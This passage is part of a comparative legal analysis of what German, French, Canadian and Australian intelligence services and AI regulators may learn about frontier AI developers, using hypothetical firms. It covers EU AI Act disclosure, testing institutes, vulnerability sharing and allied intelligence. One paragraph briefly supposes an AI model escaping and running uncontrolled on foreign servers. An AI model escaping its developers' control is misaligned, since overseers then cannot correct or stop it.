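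As in Canada, ministers would learn something about the stolen model from such reports, though the privacy rules would limit what ASD shared. ASD would need a new lawful reason to follow the company's later models.

### Request 3: a grave danger inside the country

The hidden model falls outside ASIO's usual work because it involves no listed threat. A model that helps amateurs make biological weapons could assist a terrorist, but ASIO would need some reason to connect it with a real threat. As in Canada, an extremist's attempt to obtain the model would be enough.

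The definition of politically motivated violence includes acts that "threaten or endanger any person or class of persons" whom the minister has specified in a notice to the Director-General. This part of the definition does not mention a political aim or an intention to hurt anyone. It could give the government an argument unavailable in Canada. A minister could try to specify, say, the residents of the city around the laboratory, and then claim that hiding the model endangers them.

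This would stretch the provision a long way. The provision sits beside a rule on crimes against diplomats and other protected people, which suggests Parliament had likely targets of attack in mind. It also helps define "politically motivated violence", and reckless research is neither political nor, in the ordinary sense, violent. A court would probably resist this reading, but the case might never reach one, because the minister can issue the notice alone. The Inspector-General would receive a copy and could object.

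ASIS and ASD have almost the opposite problem. Alderbrook's conduct plausibly meets a condition for ministerial authorisation because it presents a significant risk to people's safety. Helping to spread weapons of mass destruction is another condition, and neither requires a hostile motive. But a minister may authorise only work within the agency's functions, which do not include spying on a company inside Australia. If ASD learned of the danger by chance while watching a foreign customer, it could tell the Australian authorities, but the police might lack grounds to act, as in Canada.

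If the model escaped and a copy ran on servers abroad, ASIS and ASD could investigate any people or organisation operating it. Software that nobody controlled would fall outside their foreign intelligence functions, as it would outside CSE's in Canada. ASD could still help the owners of threatened systems defend them.

The position would also change if Alderbrook's chief executive flew to Singapore. The chief executive would then be an Australian outside Australia and involved in an activity that puts lives at risk. The foreign minister could argue that ASIS may covertly search the executive's laptop for evidence of the hidden model. The weakness in this argument is that section 11 applies only where people or organisations abroad affect the national interest at stake, and here the danger comes from a laboratory in Australia. The minister might reply that the executive was still directing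 the concealment from Singapore, which would satisfy the wording of section 11 for as long as the executive stayed abroad.

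## What developers disclose and whether it reaches the services

None of the four countries clearly allows its services to study a law-abiding developer in secret, but developers already disclose much of what the services would like to know. They talk to security officials about spies, send documents to regulators and give public testing institutes access to their models. A service that receives such material has not targeted anybody, so the legal question is whether the body that holds the information may pass it on and whether the service may accept it. German lawyers call this the double-door model because both the transfer and the receipt must be permitted.

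### Warnings from a service to a company

A developer with valuable model weights wants to know who might try to steal them. According to beck-aktuell, Nina Warken, the German minister responsible for the BND, says that foreign powers disguise "espionage as business". A thief may therefore first appear as an investor, a customer or a job applicant. General advice to be careful does little against this, because the company needs names and methods, which intelligence services usually keep secret.

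Canada changed its rules on such warnings in June 2024. Before then, CSIS could give a company secret information only for a few narrow purposes, such as advancing an investigation or reducing a specific threat. Otherwise it had to keep to general, unclassified briefings. Section 19(2.1) of the CSIS Act now lets it disclose information to build resilience, provided it has already given the information to the federal department or agency concerned, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to CSIS Act Disclosure Authorities*. CSIS (2025) told journalists that it made 28 such disclosures in 2024. The recipients included religious and ethnic communities, other levels of government and businesses, so AI developers are unlikely to have received many.

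These disclosures may not contain personal information about a Canadian citizen, a permanent resident or anyone in Canada, or name a Canadian company, unless the information is about the recipient. In Request 2, if CSIS suspects an Alderbrook engineer of copying weights, it can tell the company that a foreign state is targeting it and how that state recruits people. It probably can't name the engineer, because the recipient is the company. The Minister of Public Safety can approve an exception only after finding that the disclosure is essential in the public interest and that this interest clearly outweighs the invasion of privacy. CSIS had not used this exception by October 2025. It could also name the engineer under its older powers if doing so would probably reduce the threat or bring in new information.

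The July draft of the German reform goes further. The BfV can already give companies information to protect critical infrastructure and IT security. According to BDI, the draft would also let it share information to protect companies and research institutions against espionage, expressly including personal data. The BfV could therefore name the engineer to Alderbrook if the other conditions were met. The BND would have a similar power, so it could warn Alderbrook if it learned abroad that a foreign service planned to recruit one of the company's suppliers. BDI welcomes both powers but argues that they will achieve little unless the services also set up secure channels and decide who informs which company. Many companies probably want such warnings, since eight in ten expect hybrid attacks to cause a serious crisis in Germany, according to Bitkom (2026).

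In France, the DGSI gives talks to companies and publishes accounts of foreign approaches without naming the victims. The economy ministry has an economic-security office, SISSE, which watches for foreign takeovers and other threats to strategic companies and technologies. SISSE is not an intelligence service, but it works with the intelligence services. ASIO runs an outreach programme for Australian businesses, and its statute lets it communicate intelligence to anyone it considers appropriate for purposes relevant to security. This gives ASIO much more discretion than CSIS has.

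### What the company tells the service in return

A warning from CSIS often leads to a conversation with the company. The Government of Canada describes one of CSIS's older powers as the "give to get" principle, under which CSIS may disclose information to anyone if it can reasonably expect to collect new information as a result. For example, an officer might show Alderbrook the false name of a suspected recruiter and ask whether anyone at the company has met him. CSIS could keep the answer because it would concern a threat. If the company also volunteered something about its next model, CSIS could not keep that information, even if ministers would find it useful, because it would not concern a threat.

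BDI wants information to flow both ways in Germany as well. It proposes permanent, confidential meetings where companies would report what they have seen in their networks, offices and supply chains, for officials to use in their assessments. CSIS has worked with the Business Council of Canada since 2022 and in October 2025 was considering a more formal body, the Canada Security Alliance Council.

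The July draft could also require German companies that must assist a service to choose employees for security vetting and tell them that revealing the service's request is a crime. BDI complains that the draft has no procedure for employees with several nationalities and no time limits for the checks. This would affect AI companies more than most because they recruit worldwide. The vetting would tell the BfV a good deal about the employees but nothing about the models they work on.

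What a company says about a person may also reach more agencies than the company expects, because the BfV shares a database called NADIS with the domestic security services of the German states. NADIS covers people on whom any of these services has information, including those it has vetted. *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* reports that many people worry about the states' access to the database because a far-right party might soon govern the state of Saxony-Anhalt.

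France's restricted research zones produce a steadier flow of information. These are laboratories, or parts of them, whose knowledge could help a foreign economy or army, weapons proliferation or terrorists. Some are in private companies. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, coordinates the scheme. Before a researcher, doctoral student or intern may enter a zone, the institution asks the responsible ministry for an opinion, and the ministry's security officials may consult the services. Entering without permission is an offence.

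If Alderbrook placed its main research team in such a zone, the ministry would see who was joining the team and what they would work on. An official who noticed twenty applications in one spring for work on automated research would learn something about the company's direction. But the scheme is meant to stop knowledge from getting out, and the ministry does not receive the research results.

Protective security work therefore gives a service some information about a developer, but more about how its models are secured than about what they can do. An adviser who helps Alderbrook protect its weights has to know where they are, who can copy them and which of them the company values most, but has much less reason to know how well the model designs experiments. The company can also decide what to disclose and end the meetings at any time. This arrangement works tolerably for Request 2, where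 both sides want to catch the thief. It works badly for Request 3, because managers who are hiding a dangerous model are unlikely to mention it in a meeting about cybersecurity.

Australian law protects people from civil liability if they give ASIO information that they reasonably believe will help it do its job, provided that they commit no offence and cause no serious damage. An engineer who went to ASIO on her own could probably rely on this even if she had signed a confidentiality agreement. As in Canada, her report would have to help with one of the service's own tasks, and a report about a danger that involves no hostile actor may not meet that requirement.

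### What the EU AI Act makes developers report

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which applies in Germany and France, imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market. The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which broadly means models so capable that they could harm the Union on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

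A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach this threshold in about 29 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take about three days. Alderbrook, as a frontier developer, would certainly exceed it.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that a model will reach it. A company plans a large training run well in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model before its training is over. The developer must also

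- keep technical documents on the model's design, training methods, computing power and test results, and supply them on request,
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks,
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack,
- report serious incidents without undue delay.

Developers that follow a voluntary code of practice from 2025 send the Commission a report on the risks of each new model and disclose any serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days. The documents would cover several parts of Request 1, including how much compute Alderbrook used and what its tests found.

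Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documents and any further information needed to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The demand must state its legal basis and purpose. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, finds the answers insufficient or wants to investigate a systemic risk, article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the interface customers use or by deeper technical means, including the source code.

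These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties. From that date, the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not have to announce each demand for information, so a lack of publicly known cases in late 2026 is weak evidence about how it uses the powers.

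The Act's coverage is weakest for models that a company keeps to itself. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its recitals, which explain the articles, also suggest that a model used for purely internal processes may fall outside the rules if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. If Alderbrook used an unreleased model to write its code and design its next experiments, it could argue that the Act does not cover that model. The AI Office could reply that the model is essential to the products Alderbrook sells, or that it is only a later version of a model already on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support the later-version argument if both versions come from the same large training run, but they are less helpful for a wholly new model.

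In Request 3, Alderbrook's employee could report the hidden model to the AI Office, which has had a channel for whistleblowers since November 2025. EU law now protects people who report breaches of the Act. The AI Office is better placed than the BfV because it can act even if no foreign spy or political motive is involved. If it decided that the Act covered the model, it could test the model and order the company to reduce the risk. Otherwise, it might have to leave the matter to national authorities.

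### From the AI Office to a national service

Article 78 obliges the Commission, the national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It expressly protects trade secrets and source code. The Act does not require anyone to send a developer's documents to an intelligence service. The Commission may demand test results under article 91 only to supervise the company, so it would misuse the article if it demanded them because a national service had asked.

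National authorities are a more likely source. They may also ask a developer for its technical documents. Before the AI Office evaluates a model, it must consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative. A French or German official may therefore learn that an evaluation is coming, even without seeing its results.

Article 78 does not affect these authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, or a person's duty to give information under criminal law. Under article 2(3), the Act also does not affect the member states' competences in national security. A government could therefore argue that its own law decides whether a regulator may give a developer's documents to a service. The opposing argument is that article 2(3) excludes the services' own work from the Act but does not release a regulator from its duty of confidentiality, which would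 otherwise give little protection to any company of interest to a service.

The second reading seems better for documents that a company had to submit under EU law. In its *Privacy International* judgment of October 2020, the Court of Justice held that EU law applied when Britain made telecommunications companies send data to its intelligence services, even though the purpose was national security. But that case concerned transfers from companies, and the court has not settled whether EU law also applies when one public authority passes information to another. Under either reading, passing on a warning about a real attack would be easier to justify than passing on a complete file on Alderbrook's progress.

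Germany's implementing law is stricter about the data in a non-public register it sets up for high-risk AI systems used in critical infrastructure, such as a system that controls part of a power grid. The Federal Network Agency, Germany's main AI regulator, keeps the register and may share entries with the Commission, the market authorities that need them and other bodies named in the AI Act. Under the version in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), which the committee adopted on 10 June, the agency may not send the data to third parties. A German intelligence service appears to be such a third party, since neither the AI Act nor the implementing law gives it a role in the register.

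A service would learn little about frontier research from the register anyway. The register lists particular uses of AI, so Alderbrook would appear in it only if it supplied a system for one of those uses. But the clause shows how easily a legislature can close the first door when it wants to, and the AI Act has no equally plain sentence about frontier developers' documents.

### The testing institutes

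Governments have also set up institutes to study what advanced models can do. These institutes mostly depend on developers' consent, and some are much closer to the security authorities than others.

| Country | Body and legal basis | Access to models | Distance from the services |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), a network of existing bodies without legal personality | By agreement | Small: the SGDSN helps to steer it, and the national cybersecurity agency is a member |
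| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, set up by government decision within the innovation ministry | By agreement | Larger: a civilian ministry runs it, with research by a public laboratory and a charity |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute, set up by government decision within the industry department | By agreement | Larger, though ASD may lend technical help |
| Germany | No close equivalent; the cybersecurity agency BSI tests the security of AI under its own statute | By agreement, or by examining products on the market or meant for it | Small: the interior ministry supervises it, as it does the BfV |

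Canada's institute dates from November 2024, and Australia's began work in 2026. A Canadian bill that would have regulated powerful AI systems died in parliament in January 2025, so no statute requires companies to hand over a model to the Canadian institute. If Alderbrook refuses to lend its next model to either institute, the institute can repeat the request but cannot compel the company to comply.

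The BSI has a stronger position in one respect, because its statute lets it examine IT products that are on the market or on their way there, and ask manufacturers for technical details, for the purpose of IT security. Testing whether Alderbrook's model could take over a customer's computer would fit that purpose, but testing how much biology the model knows would fit poorly.

France launched INESIA in early 2025. It includes the cybersecurity agency, the computer-science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The economy ministry and the SGDSN steer it. The SGDSN prepares defence and security decisions for the prime minister, but it is not an intelligence service and has no power to bug Alderbrook's offices. If Alderbrook let INESIA test an unreleased model, the SGDSN could pass the results to the prime minister without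 any intelligence service collecting them.

This would largely satisfy Request 1, and it suggests that distance from the services is a rather poor measure of secrecy. The terms on which the company lent the model matter more. Those terms might restrict the results to the testers, allow a summary for ministers or let the institute warn other authorities about a danger. A developer would be wise to insist on precise terms, and a government that wants to test the next model has a good reason to keep its word.

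The institutes are also likely to notice different things. A tester with a week's access to a model can measure its ability to hack or to explain a dangerous procedure, but would need staff interviews and internal records to find out whether AI does most of the developer's research.

### National rules on passing information on

Where an agreement or a special statute does not settle the matter, general law does, and the four countries again differ.

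| Country | What a civil authority may or must do | Effect on a report about Alderbrook's model |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal authorities must tell the BfV of facts that reveal espionage or violent extremism | Required if the report shows foreign theft; no such duty for technical progress |
| France | An authority may give a service information that is strictly necessary for its work and useful for the listed national interests, even if the law protects it as a secret | Permitted, if the economic purpose covers monitoring a company |
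| Canada | A federal institution may inform CSIS, CSE and other listed bodies about activities that undermine the country's security | Permitted if the report shows such an activity and the recipient has a role in dealing with it |
| Australia | Privacy law does not restrict the disclosure of personal data to ASIO, ASIS or ASD | Permitted for personal data; contracts and secrecy rules may still protect trade secrets |

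The French rule, which dates from 2021, is the most generous to the services, and it makes the uncertainty about the economic purpose more important. A service that wanted to copy Alderbrook's files would have to convince the CNCTR, but a ministry that already holds a report on the company needs only to judge that the service needs the report for its work. Article 78 still binds French regulators when they obtain a document under the AI Act, but papers submitted under other laws and the results of voluntary tests are less protected.

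Canada's rule comes from the Security of Canada Information Disclosure Act. Its definition of activities that undermine security includes those that threaten the lives or security of people in Canada, so it is wider than the list of threats in the CSIS Act. If the Canadian institute found that Alderbrook's model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it might lawfully alert the police or the Public Health Agency, which are both on the Act's list of recipients. CSIS is also on the list, but it would still need a threat within its own statute, and this finding would not meet that requirement.

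The same is true of Request 1 in Germany and Australia. A regulator's permission to share a document does not give the BND a task inside Germany or make Alderbrook a foreign organisation for ASIS. ASIO would again have the best argument, at least for a report on how well Alderbrook protects its weights.

### A duty to inform: the BSI and the BND

Section 10(2) of Germany's July draft would require certain public bodies to send the BND information. Many of them can now choose whether to do so. BDI names the BSI, the BfV, the police, customs, the tax authorities, the office that investigates suspicious payments and the office for migration and refugees, among others. The BSI's duty is the most relevant to AI developers, because AI developers now find many software flaws.

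Suppose Alderbrook's unreleased model finds a zero-day flaw in a program that millions of companies use, meaning that the program's maker does not know about the flaw and so has not fixed it. Alderbrook reports it to the BSI in confidence, and the BSI alerts the maker, which starts work on a fix. Until now, a company could assume that everyone involved wanted the flaw fixed.

The duty to tell the BND as well would change that. According to Schantz, the drafters' notes say that the BND wants to use the flaw before the maker repairs it. The BND could, for instance, use it to enter a foreign ministry's computers. The notes explain that buying or searching for such flaws is expensive and takes many staff. BDI reports that the duty is also meant to remove legal doubts about what the BSI may send and to let the two agencies exchange information early in a cyber incident.

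Schantz objects that the draft resolves the conflict between espionage and IT security entirely at the expense of security. In a 2021 decision that he quotes, the Constitutional Court held that the state has a duty to protect people when it knows of a flaw and the manufacturer does not. An authority that wants to keep a flaw open must weigh the danger that others will learn of it against the benefit of using it, and must report it to the manufacturer unless the interest in keeping it open prevails. Parliament has never set up a procedure for this. Schantz doubts that one would still work, given how quickly AI now finds and exploits flaws, and asks whether the law should give priority to closing them instead.

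The German internet industry association eco makes a similar point in *BND Reform* (2026). Sometimes only a few hours pass between the discovery of a flaw and its repair, and eco wants the state to spend those hours on the repair. It also notes that criminals and foreign services can use the same flaws as the BND. *BND Reform* responds to the bill that the cabinet adopted on 12 August, which still contained the duty. It is unconfirmed whether the November amendments changed that duty.

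The government has a reasonable case for telling the BND about some flaws. The agency watches foreign hackers, so it may be the first to notice them using a flaw, and it could then warn potential victims. This supports sharing flaws for defence, but it does not justify an automatic duty whose stated purpose includes using them, or skipping the weighing that the court requires.

To stop the BND from using Alderbrook's reports to gauge how well Alderbrook's model can hack, the law would only have to require the BSI to remove the finder's name and send reports one at a time. The BND needs to know only how the flaw works. The available descriptions of the draft do not make clear whether the BSI would have to withhold the name.

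If the duty makes people less willing to report flaws, as Schantz fears, the state may learn less. Alderbrook could avoid the BSI by writing directly to the makers of the affected programs, where no other law requires it to report to the agency. The BND would then receive nothing, and the BSI would lose early warning of flaws that threaten German hospitals and power stations. Australia took the opposite approach in 2024, when it limited what ASD may pass on.

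## Foreign-owned developers and intelligence from allies

The statutes that keep an intelligence service from studying Alderbrook leave it fairly free to study a developer in California or Hangzhou. *Extraterritorial bulk surveillance after the German BND Act judgment* (Rojszczak, 2021) observes that most democracies clearly restrict what their foreign intelligence services may do at home. A German chancellor could therefore lawfully receive a secret assessment of the next American model and still have to rely on a company in Munich to volunteer information about its own.

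Two good reasons support this difference. A government that spies on its own companies and citizens can use what it learns against critics and political opponents. It also usually has open ways to get information at home, such as inspectors and courts, but has no such powers over a laboratory in Hangzhou. The second reason is weaker for AI than for most industries, because regulators often have no right to see a model that a developer uses only internally.

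"Lawful" here refers only to the law of the service's own country. A BND officer who paid an engineer in San Francisco for model weights might be acting within German law but would still be committing serious crimes under American law.

### One American company in three legal forms

Much depends on a developer's legal form. Suppose Larkfield, a Californian company not suspected of any wrongdoing, trains frontier models at home and also has forty researchers in each of the four countries. The researchers may work for a subsidiary, which is a separate company under local law that Larkfield owns, or for a branch, which is an office of the Californian company itself.

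| Country | Larkfield in California | Local subsidiary | Local branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The BND may study it | Same protection as a German-owned company | No protection as a company, but its staff in Germany have it |
| France | The DGSE may study it for a listed purpose | Ordinary domestic procedure | Ordinary domestic procedure |
| Canada | CSE may study it | CSIS and CSE may not target it for foreign intelligence | CSIS may target it if ministers ask; CSE probably may not |
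| Australia | ASIS and ASD may study it | Some protection from ASIO, none as an "Australian person" | No protection as a company |

Under German law, Larkfield's engineers in California have some protection from the BND even though the company has none. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2020), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, held that people do not lose their fundamental rights by acting for a foreign company. The BND must therefore follow the rules on purposes and oversight when it intercepts the engineers' messages. If one of them is a German citizen, the BND may not intercept her messages, with narrow exceptions for serious danger. Its filters would have to remove her messages from the laboratory's correspondence while keeping her American colleague's.

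A foreign developer's subsidiary in Munich counts as a domestic legal person because its seat is in Germany. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, may not intercept the subsidiary's data to find out what the parent company is planning. But it may ask the subsidiary's manager about the parent's work in California, because that is information about a foreign country. Within Cohere's group, Aleph Alpha would still be protected as a German company, but the BND could study the group's work in Toronto.

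A branch in Munich is part of the American company, so it is not a domestic legal person. The BND still may not intercept messages from the branch's staff, because they are people in Germany. But a lawyer for the BND could argue that the ban does not cover data that no person sends, such as test results that a server in Munich transfers to California every night.

Foreign ownership matters more for telecommunications providers, because of the proposed power to enter foreign-controlled ones in secret. According to Schantz, the power would cover most German providers, including O2 and Vodafone, and its drafters simply assume that foreign parents will tell their subsidiaries not to cooperate. He asks whether EU law allows Germany to treat owners from other member states this way. An American parent could give an AI subsidiary the same instruction, so a later government could use the same reasoning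 to extend the power to AI developers.

Canada's incorporation test makes the choice between a subsidiary and a branch more important than in the other three countries. Section 16 of the CSIS Act exempts a subsidiary incorporated in Canada but not a branch, so CSIS could collect intelligence on Larkfield through the company's Toronto office if ministers asked. CSIS still could not direct the collection at staff who are Canadian citizens or permanent residents, which would make it harder if their computers held most of the files. CSE may not target any person in Canada, and "person" in Canadian statutes normally includes a company, so CSE probably could not target the branch.

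The place-of-incorporation test is easy for officials to apply, but Larkfield could end its exposure to section 16 in Toronto by incorporating a subsidiary there, which costs a few hundred dollars. A developer from Hangzhou could do the same. CSIS could then investigate that subsidiary only if it suspected a threat, such as secret work for the Chinese state.

In Australia, Larkfield's Sydney subsidiary is not an "Australian person" because it is under foreign control, but the ASIO Act still protects it. Larkfield's plans in California remain foreign even if a copy is in Sydney, though ASIS and ASD would leave a search in Sydney to ASIO. It is uncertain whether ASIO could get a warrant for the parent's plans if they were on the subsidiary's servers. This question would not arise if Larkfield had a Sydney branch instead, because the servers would belong to the foreign company itself.

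In France, the subsidiary and the branch would both come under the domestic procedure. But the economic purpose might justify surveillance of Larkfield more easily than of Alderbrook. On the protective reading, the services defend Alderbrook's research, possibly against a foreign competitor. A government lawyer could argue that France needs to know whether Larkfield's Paris office is absorbing French research. The Constitutional Council's view that surveillance must serve public order would still count against a request based only on ordinary competition.

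A researcher at the Paris branch may use an email account and a phone that head office in California set up. It is unclear whether these count as French identifiers, so she could have less protection from the DGSE's interception system than a colleague with a French number.

### Asking an ally and accepting a gift

A service that may not study Alderbrook could also learn about it from an ally. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, has read Alderbrook's internal email and knows how well its next model performs. American law gives foreign companies abroad little protection, so the NSA may have acted lawfully under it. Allies do take an interest in each other's industries. According to NSA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2015, the agency wanted information on French export contracts worth more than $200 million.

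Alderbrook's own government may have asked the NSA for this information, or the NSA may have offered it unasked. If the government asked, it chose the target and acted through the NSA. If the NSA offered, nobody in Alderbrook's own country chose it as a target, and a service that refused to read the report might miss a warning. But an unrequested report can easily lead to a request, since a service that replies with thanks and a list of further questions is asking for another report.

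The rulings of the European Court of Human Rights bind Germany and France. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the court held that intelligence services must have a basis in domestic law to ask a country outside the European human rights convention, such as the United States, for intercepted messages. The law must also prevent services from using such requests to evade the limits on their own surveillance, and an independent body must supervise the requests.

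#### Germany

Germany's constitutional court had addressed the same danger a year earlier in its ruling on the BND. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020, official English version) forbids a *Ringtausch*, an exchange in a circle. Suppose the BND may read Larkfield's email but not Alderbrook's, and the NSA may read Alderbrook's but not Larkfield's. If the two agencies swapped results, both governments would have spied on their own companies without either agency breaking its own statute.

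The court accepted cooperation in principle. The BND may even use its powers for an ally's purposes, if these are comparable to its own legitimate purposes and compatible with German foreign policy. But parliament must regulate both directions of the exchange by statute, including giving search terms to a partner and receiving the data the partner finds. The 2021 BND Act has a section on collection by foreign public bodies, but this does not help with Request 1, because Alderbrook's progress is outside the BND's task whoever collects the information.

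The judges were less strict about information the BND had not requested. They required a law on how far the BND may receive and use such information about particular people if there are signs that it comes from surveillance of communications inside Germany. They did not say what that law must contain, because parliament had not yet passed one for them to review. Their wording also leaves unclear which rules apply to a table of test scores that identifies nobody.

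If the NSA did send Alderbrook's emails to the BND, the BND would learn that an ally was spying on a German company. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that the German state has a duty to protect people under its jurisdiction from foreign surveillance that violates their rights, and that cooperation does not release it from this duty. The BfV's task of investigating espionage has no exception for friendly countries. At least in principle, then, the German authorities should ask how the NSA got the emails.

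The judgment also covers the search terms that allies ask the BND to run over its own intercepted traffic. Such requests had already caused serious problems. In 2015 it emerged that the BND had received American search terms aimed at European targets, reportedly including the aerospace companies EADS and Eurocopter. Kurt Graulich, a former judge whom the government appointed to investigate, examined a list of nearly 40,000 terms that the BND had rejected.

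Under the judgment, a partner must explain why it wants a search term used. The BND must then check the terms and the resulting matches, first automatically and then by hand in random samples, and remove data about Germans and people in Germany. The partner must promise to delete any such data that it recognises later. The promise need not be binding under international law, but it must be effective in practice. If the NSA submitted the address of Alderbrook's chief scientist as a search term, the BND would have to reject it.

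The rules are stricter if the BND gives a partner a whole set of traffic data to analyse. It may do so only if there are signs of a specific danger, such as an imminent coordinated cyberattack, and the partner must promise to keep the data for no longer than six months.

The July draft of the reform could weaken these safeguards. According to Schantz, it would let the BND pass unfiltered communications to foreign services, including messages between people in Germany. The draft limits cooperation, but Schantz finds it unclear how the BND could apply those limits to data that nobody has examined. If the BND passed on data that included Alderbrook's email, an ally could analyse it and send a report back to Germany, which would be the exchange that the court prohibited.

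#### Australia

In Australia, ASIS, ASD and AGO need a minister's authorisation before they ask a foreign partner to produce intelligence on an Australian person. The Parliament of Australia's explanatory memorandum describes this as a long-standing requirement that the 2021 bill merely made explicit. The minister may authorise a request only on the same grounds as an operation by the agency itself, so ASD could not ask the NSA how good Alderbrook's next model is.

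The same bill let the head of an agency act in an emergency without a minister's approval, if an Australian's safety is at imminent risk and it is reasonable to believe the person would agree. The agency head must tell the minister within eight hours. An agency might use this power to find an Alderbrook engineer held abroad by kidnappers, but could not use it to spy on a company that would obviously object.

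The rule on requests has two gaps. Larkfield's Sydney subsidiary is not an Australian person, so ASD could ask about it without this kind of authorisation, as long as the question concerned an organisation abroad. The rule also does not apply to ASIO, which may cooperate with foreign authorities that its minister has approved. ASIO's questions must still be relevant to security.

An unrequested report needs no authorisation, because the Australian agency has not asked anyone to collect anything. The privacy rules then determine whether the agency may keep the report and whom it may tell. The agency could probably pass on a warning that someone had stolen Alderbrook's weights. Circulating the company's test results among ministers would be much harder to justify.

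#### Canada

CSE's former watchdog believed that CSE could not ask a partner to target a Canadian on its behalf. In 2013 Richard Mosley, a Federal Court judge, reached a similar conclusion about CSIS. He found that CSIS had obtained warrants against Canadians abroad without telling the court that it would ask foreign agencies to help intercept their messages, and he held that CSIS's general power to investigate did not authorise those requests. An appeal court upheld his finding that CSIS had not been candid. Parliament changed the law in 2015 so that judges could issue warrants for investigations outside Canada.

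In Alderbrook's case, the statute's limits therefore still apply. CSIS could seek a warrant only if there were a threat or a foreign subject, and Request 1 involves neither. CSIS and CSE may both make arrangements with foreign agencies if ministers approve, but an arrangement cannot authorize either agency to act for a purpose outside its statute.

Canadian law allows the services to receive information they did not ask for. CSIS could keep an American warning about spies at Alderbrook if keeping it was strictly necessary to investigate the threat. CSE would have to be more careful, because NSIRA's finding about the Canadian's device should also apply to a copy of an Alderbrook server from the NSA. CSE could probably identify the files on it but not study them.

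Canada also sends data to its allies. In January 2016 the government disclosed that CSE had sent its partners metadata without properly concealing details that could identify Canadians. CSE had by then stopped sharing that kind of metadata. An ally could use such records to work out who at Alderbrook talks to whom, without any Canadian agency having targeted the company.

#### France

French intelligence law has no express rule on asking an ally to watch a French company. A French service must follow the procedure with the CNCTR, the body that checks surveillance, when it uses one of the listed techniques, and a request to the NSA is not one of them. The DGSE would still have to act within its mission, and the European court's ruling would apply, but the CNCTR would probably not learn of the request.

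The CNCTR may ask the prime minister for anything it needs to do its work, with an explicit exception for material from foreign services or international organisations. It can therefore inspect what the DGSI copied from Alderbrook's computers, but not a report from the US government about the same computers. Parliament's intelligence delegation, which dates from 2007, may not examine exchanges with foreign services either.

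This is hard to reconcile with the European court's demand for independent supervision. It also makes getting intelligence from allies more attractive in France than in the other three countries. The main practical obstacle is that the DGSI is responsible for stopping foreign services from spying on French industry. A prime minister who invited the NSA into a French AI laboratory would be working against the DGSI, and the NSA would keep a copy of everything it found.

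### Who may pass the information on

Under the *third-party rule*, intelligence services normally share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without the sender's consent. In the rule's strict form, the recipient needs consent even to share the information with other authorities in its own country. A detail that seems harmless to the recipient may reveal who supplied it, for example if only three people attended the meeting it describes.

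The rule began as a custom among services, but German constitutional law now partly requires it. The BND must generally obtain a foreign service's promise to pass on BND information only with the BND's consent. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, the BND must also have a right to information from the foreign service.

Under the rule, an agency that knows of a danger involving a developer may be unable to tell those who could act on it. Suppose an American agency has a source at Alderbrook and tells CSIS about the hidden model in Request 3. CSIS has no power to investigate the company, and the rule bars it from alerting the police or the Public Health Agency until the Americans agree. They might approve a version that leaves out anything that could identify the source. In Request 2, CSIS would need the same consent before using an American tip to warn Alderbrook about a thief.

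The German government cited this problem to argue for giving the BND powers to act. Under the July draft, the BND could take active measures against a foreign power inside Germany if secrecy prevented it from passing the information to the authority normally responsible. If an ally revealed that a foreign state was keeping Alderbrook's stolen weights on a server in Frankfurt, the BND might itself disable the server. Schantz expects that secrecy will usually be an obstacle to passing on information from a partner. He objects that which German authority may act would then depend on the customs of intelligence services.

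His objection is persuasive in constitutional law, since a foreign agency should not be able to enlarge the BND's powers by attaching a condition to a document. But it leaves open what an official should do if the ally refuses consent and the danger is real. The government's wider aim is to make the German services more useful to their allies. Hausding reports that Alexander Dobrindt, the interior minister, told the Bundestag that the reform would make the services full partners in the fight against terrorism. A service that contributes more may get consent more easily.

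The rule can also keep information from overseers. In 2016 the German court allowed the government to withhold the NSA's search terms from a parliamentary inquiry because it had promised the Americans secrecy. In 2020 the court held that the BND's new oversight bodies must not face the same obstacle. NSIRA and Australia's Inspector-General can also examine what allies have sent, but the CNCTR cannot.

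### What the Five Eyes have promised each other

Canada and Australia share signals intelligence with the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand as members of the Five Eyes. People often say that these countries do not spy on each other. If that were a legal rule, it would protect Alderbrook from the NSA, and American developers from CSE and ASD.

The group's founding text, a March 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain, does not contain such a rule. The two governments agreed to share what they learned from *foreign communications*, and their definition of foreign countries excluded the United States, Britain and the Commonwealth. This kept each government's communications out of the shared work, but did not forbid the other government to collect them alone.

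According to a draft NSA directive from 2005, leaked by Edward Snowden and published by *The Guardian* in 2013, the agreement had led to a common understanding that the American and British governments would not target each other's citizens, but each reserved the right to do so on its own when its interests required it. Other leaked documents show that from 2007 the NSA could keep and analyse Britons' telephone numbers and email addresses that it had collected incidentally.

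The restraint is therefore a custom that governments can set aside. Alderbrook could not enforce it in court and would probably never learn of a breach. It may not even cover companies, because the usual descriptions refer to citizens or persons.

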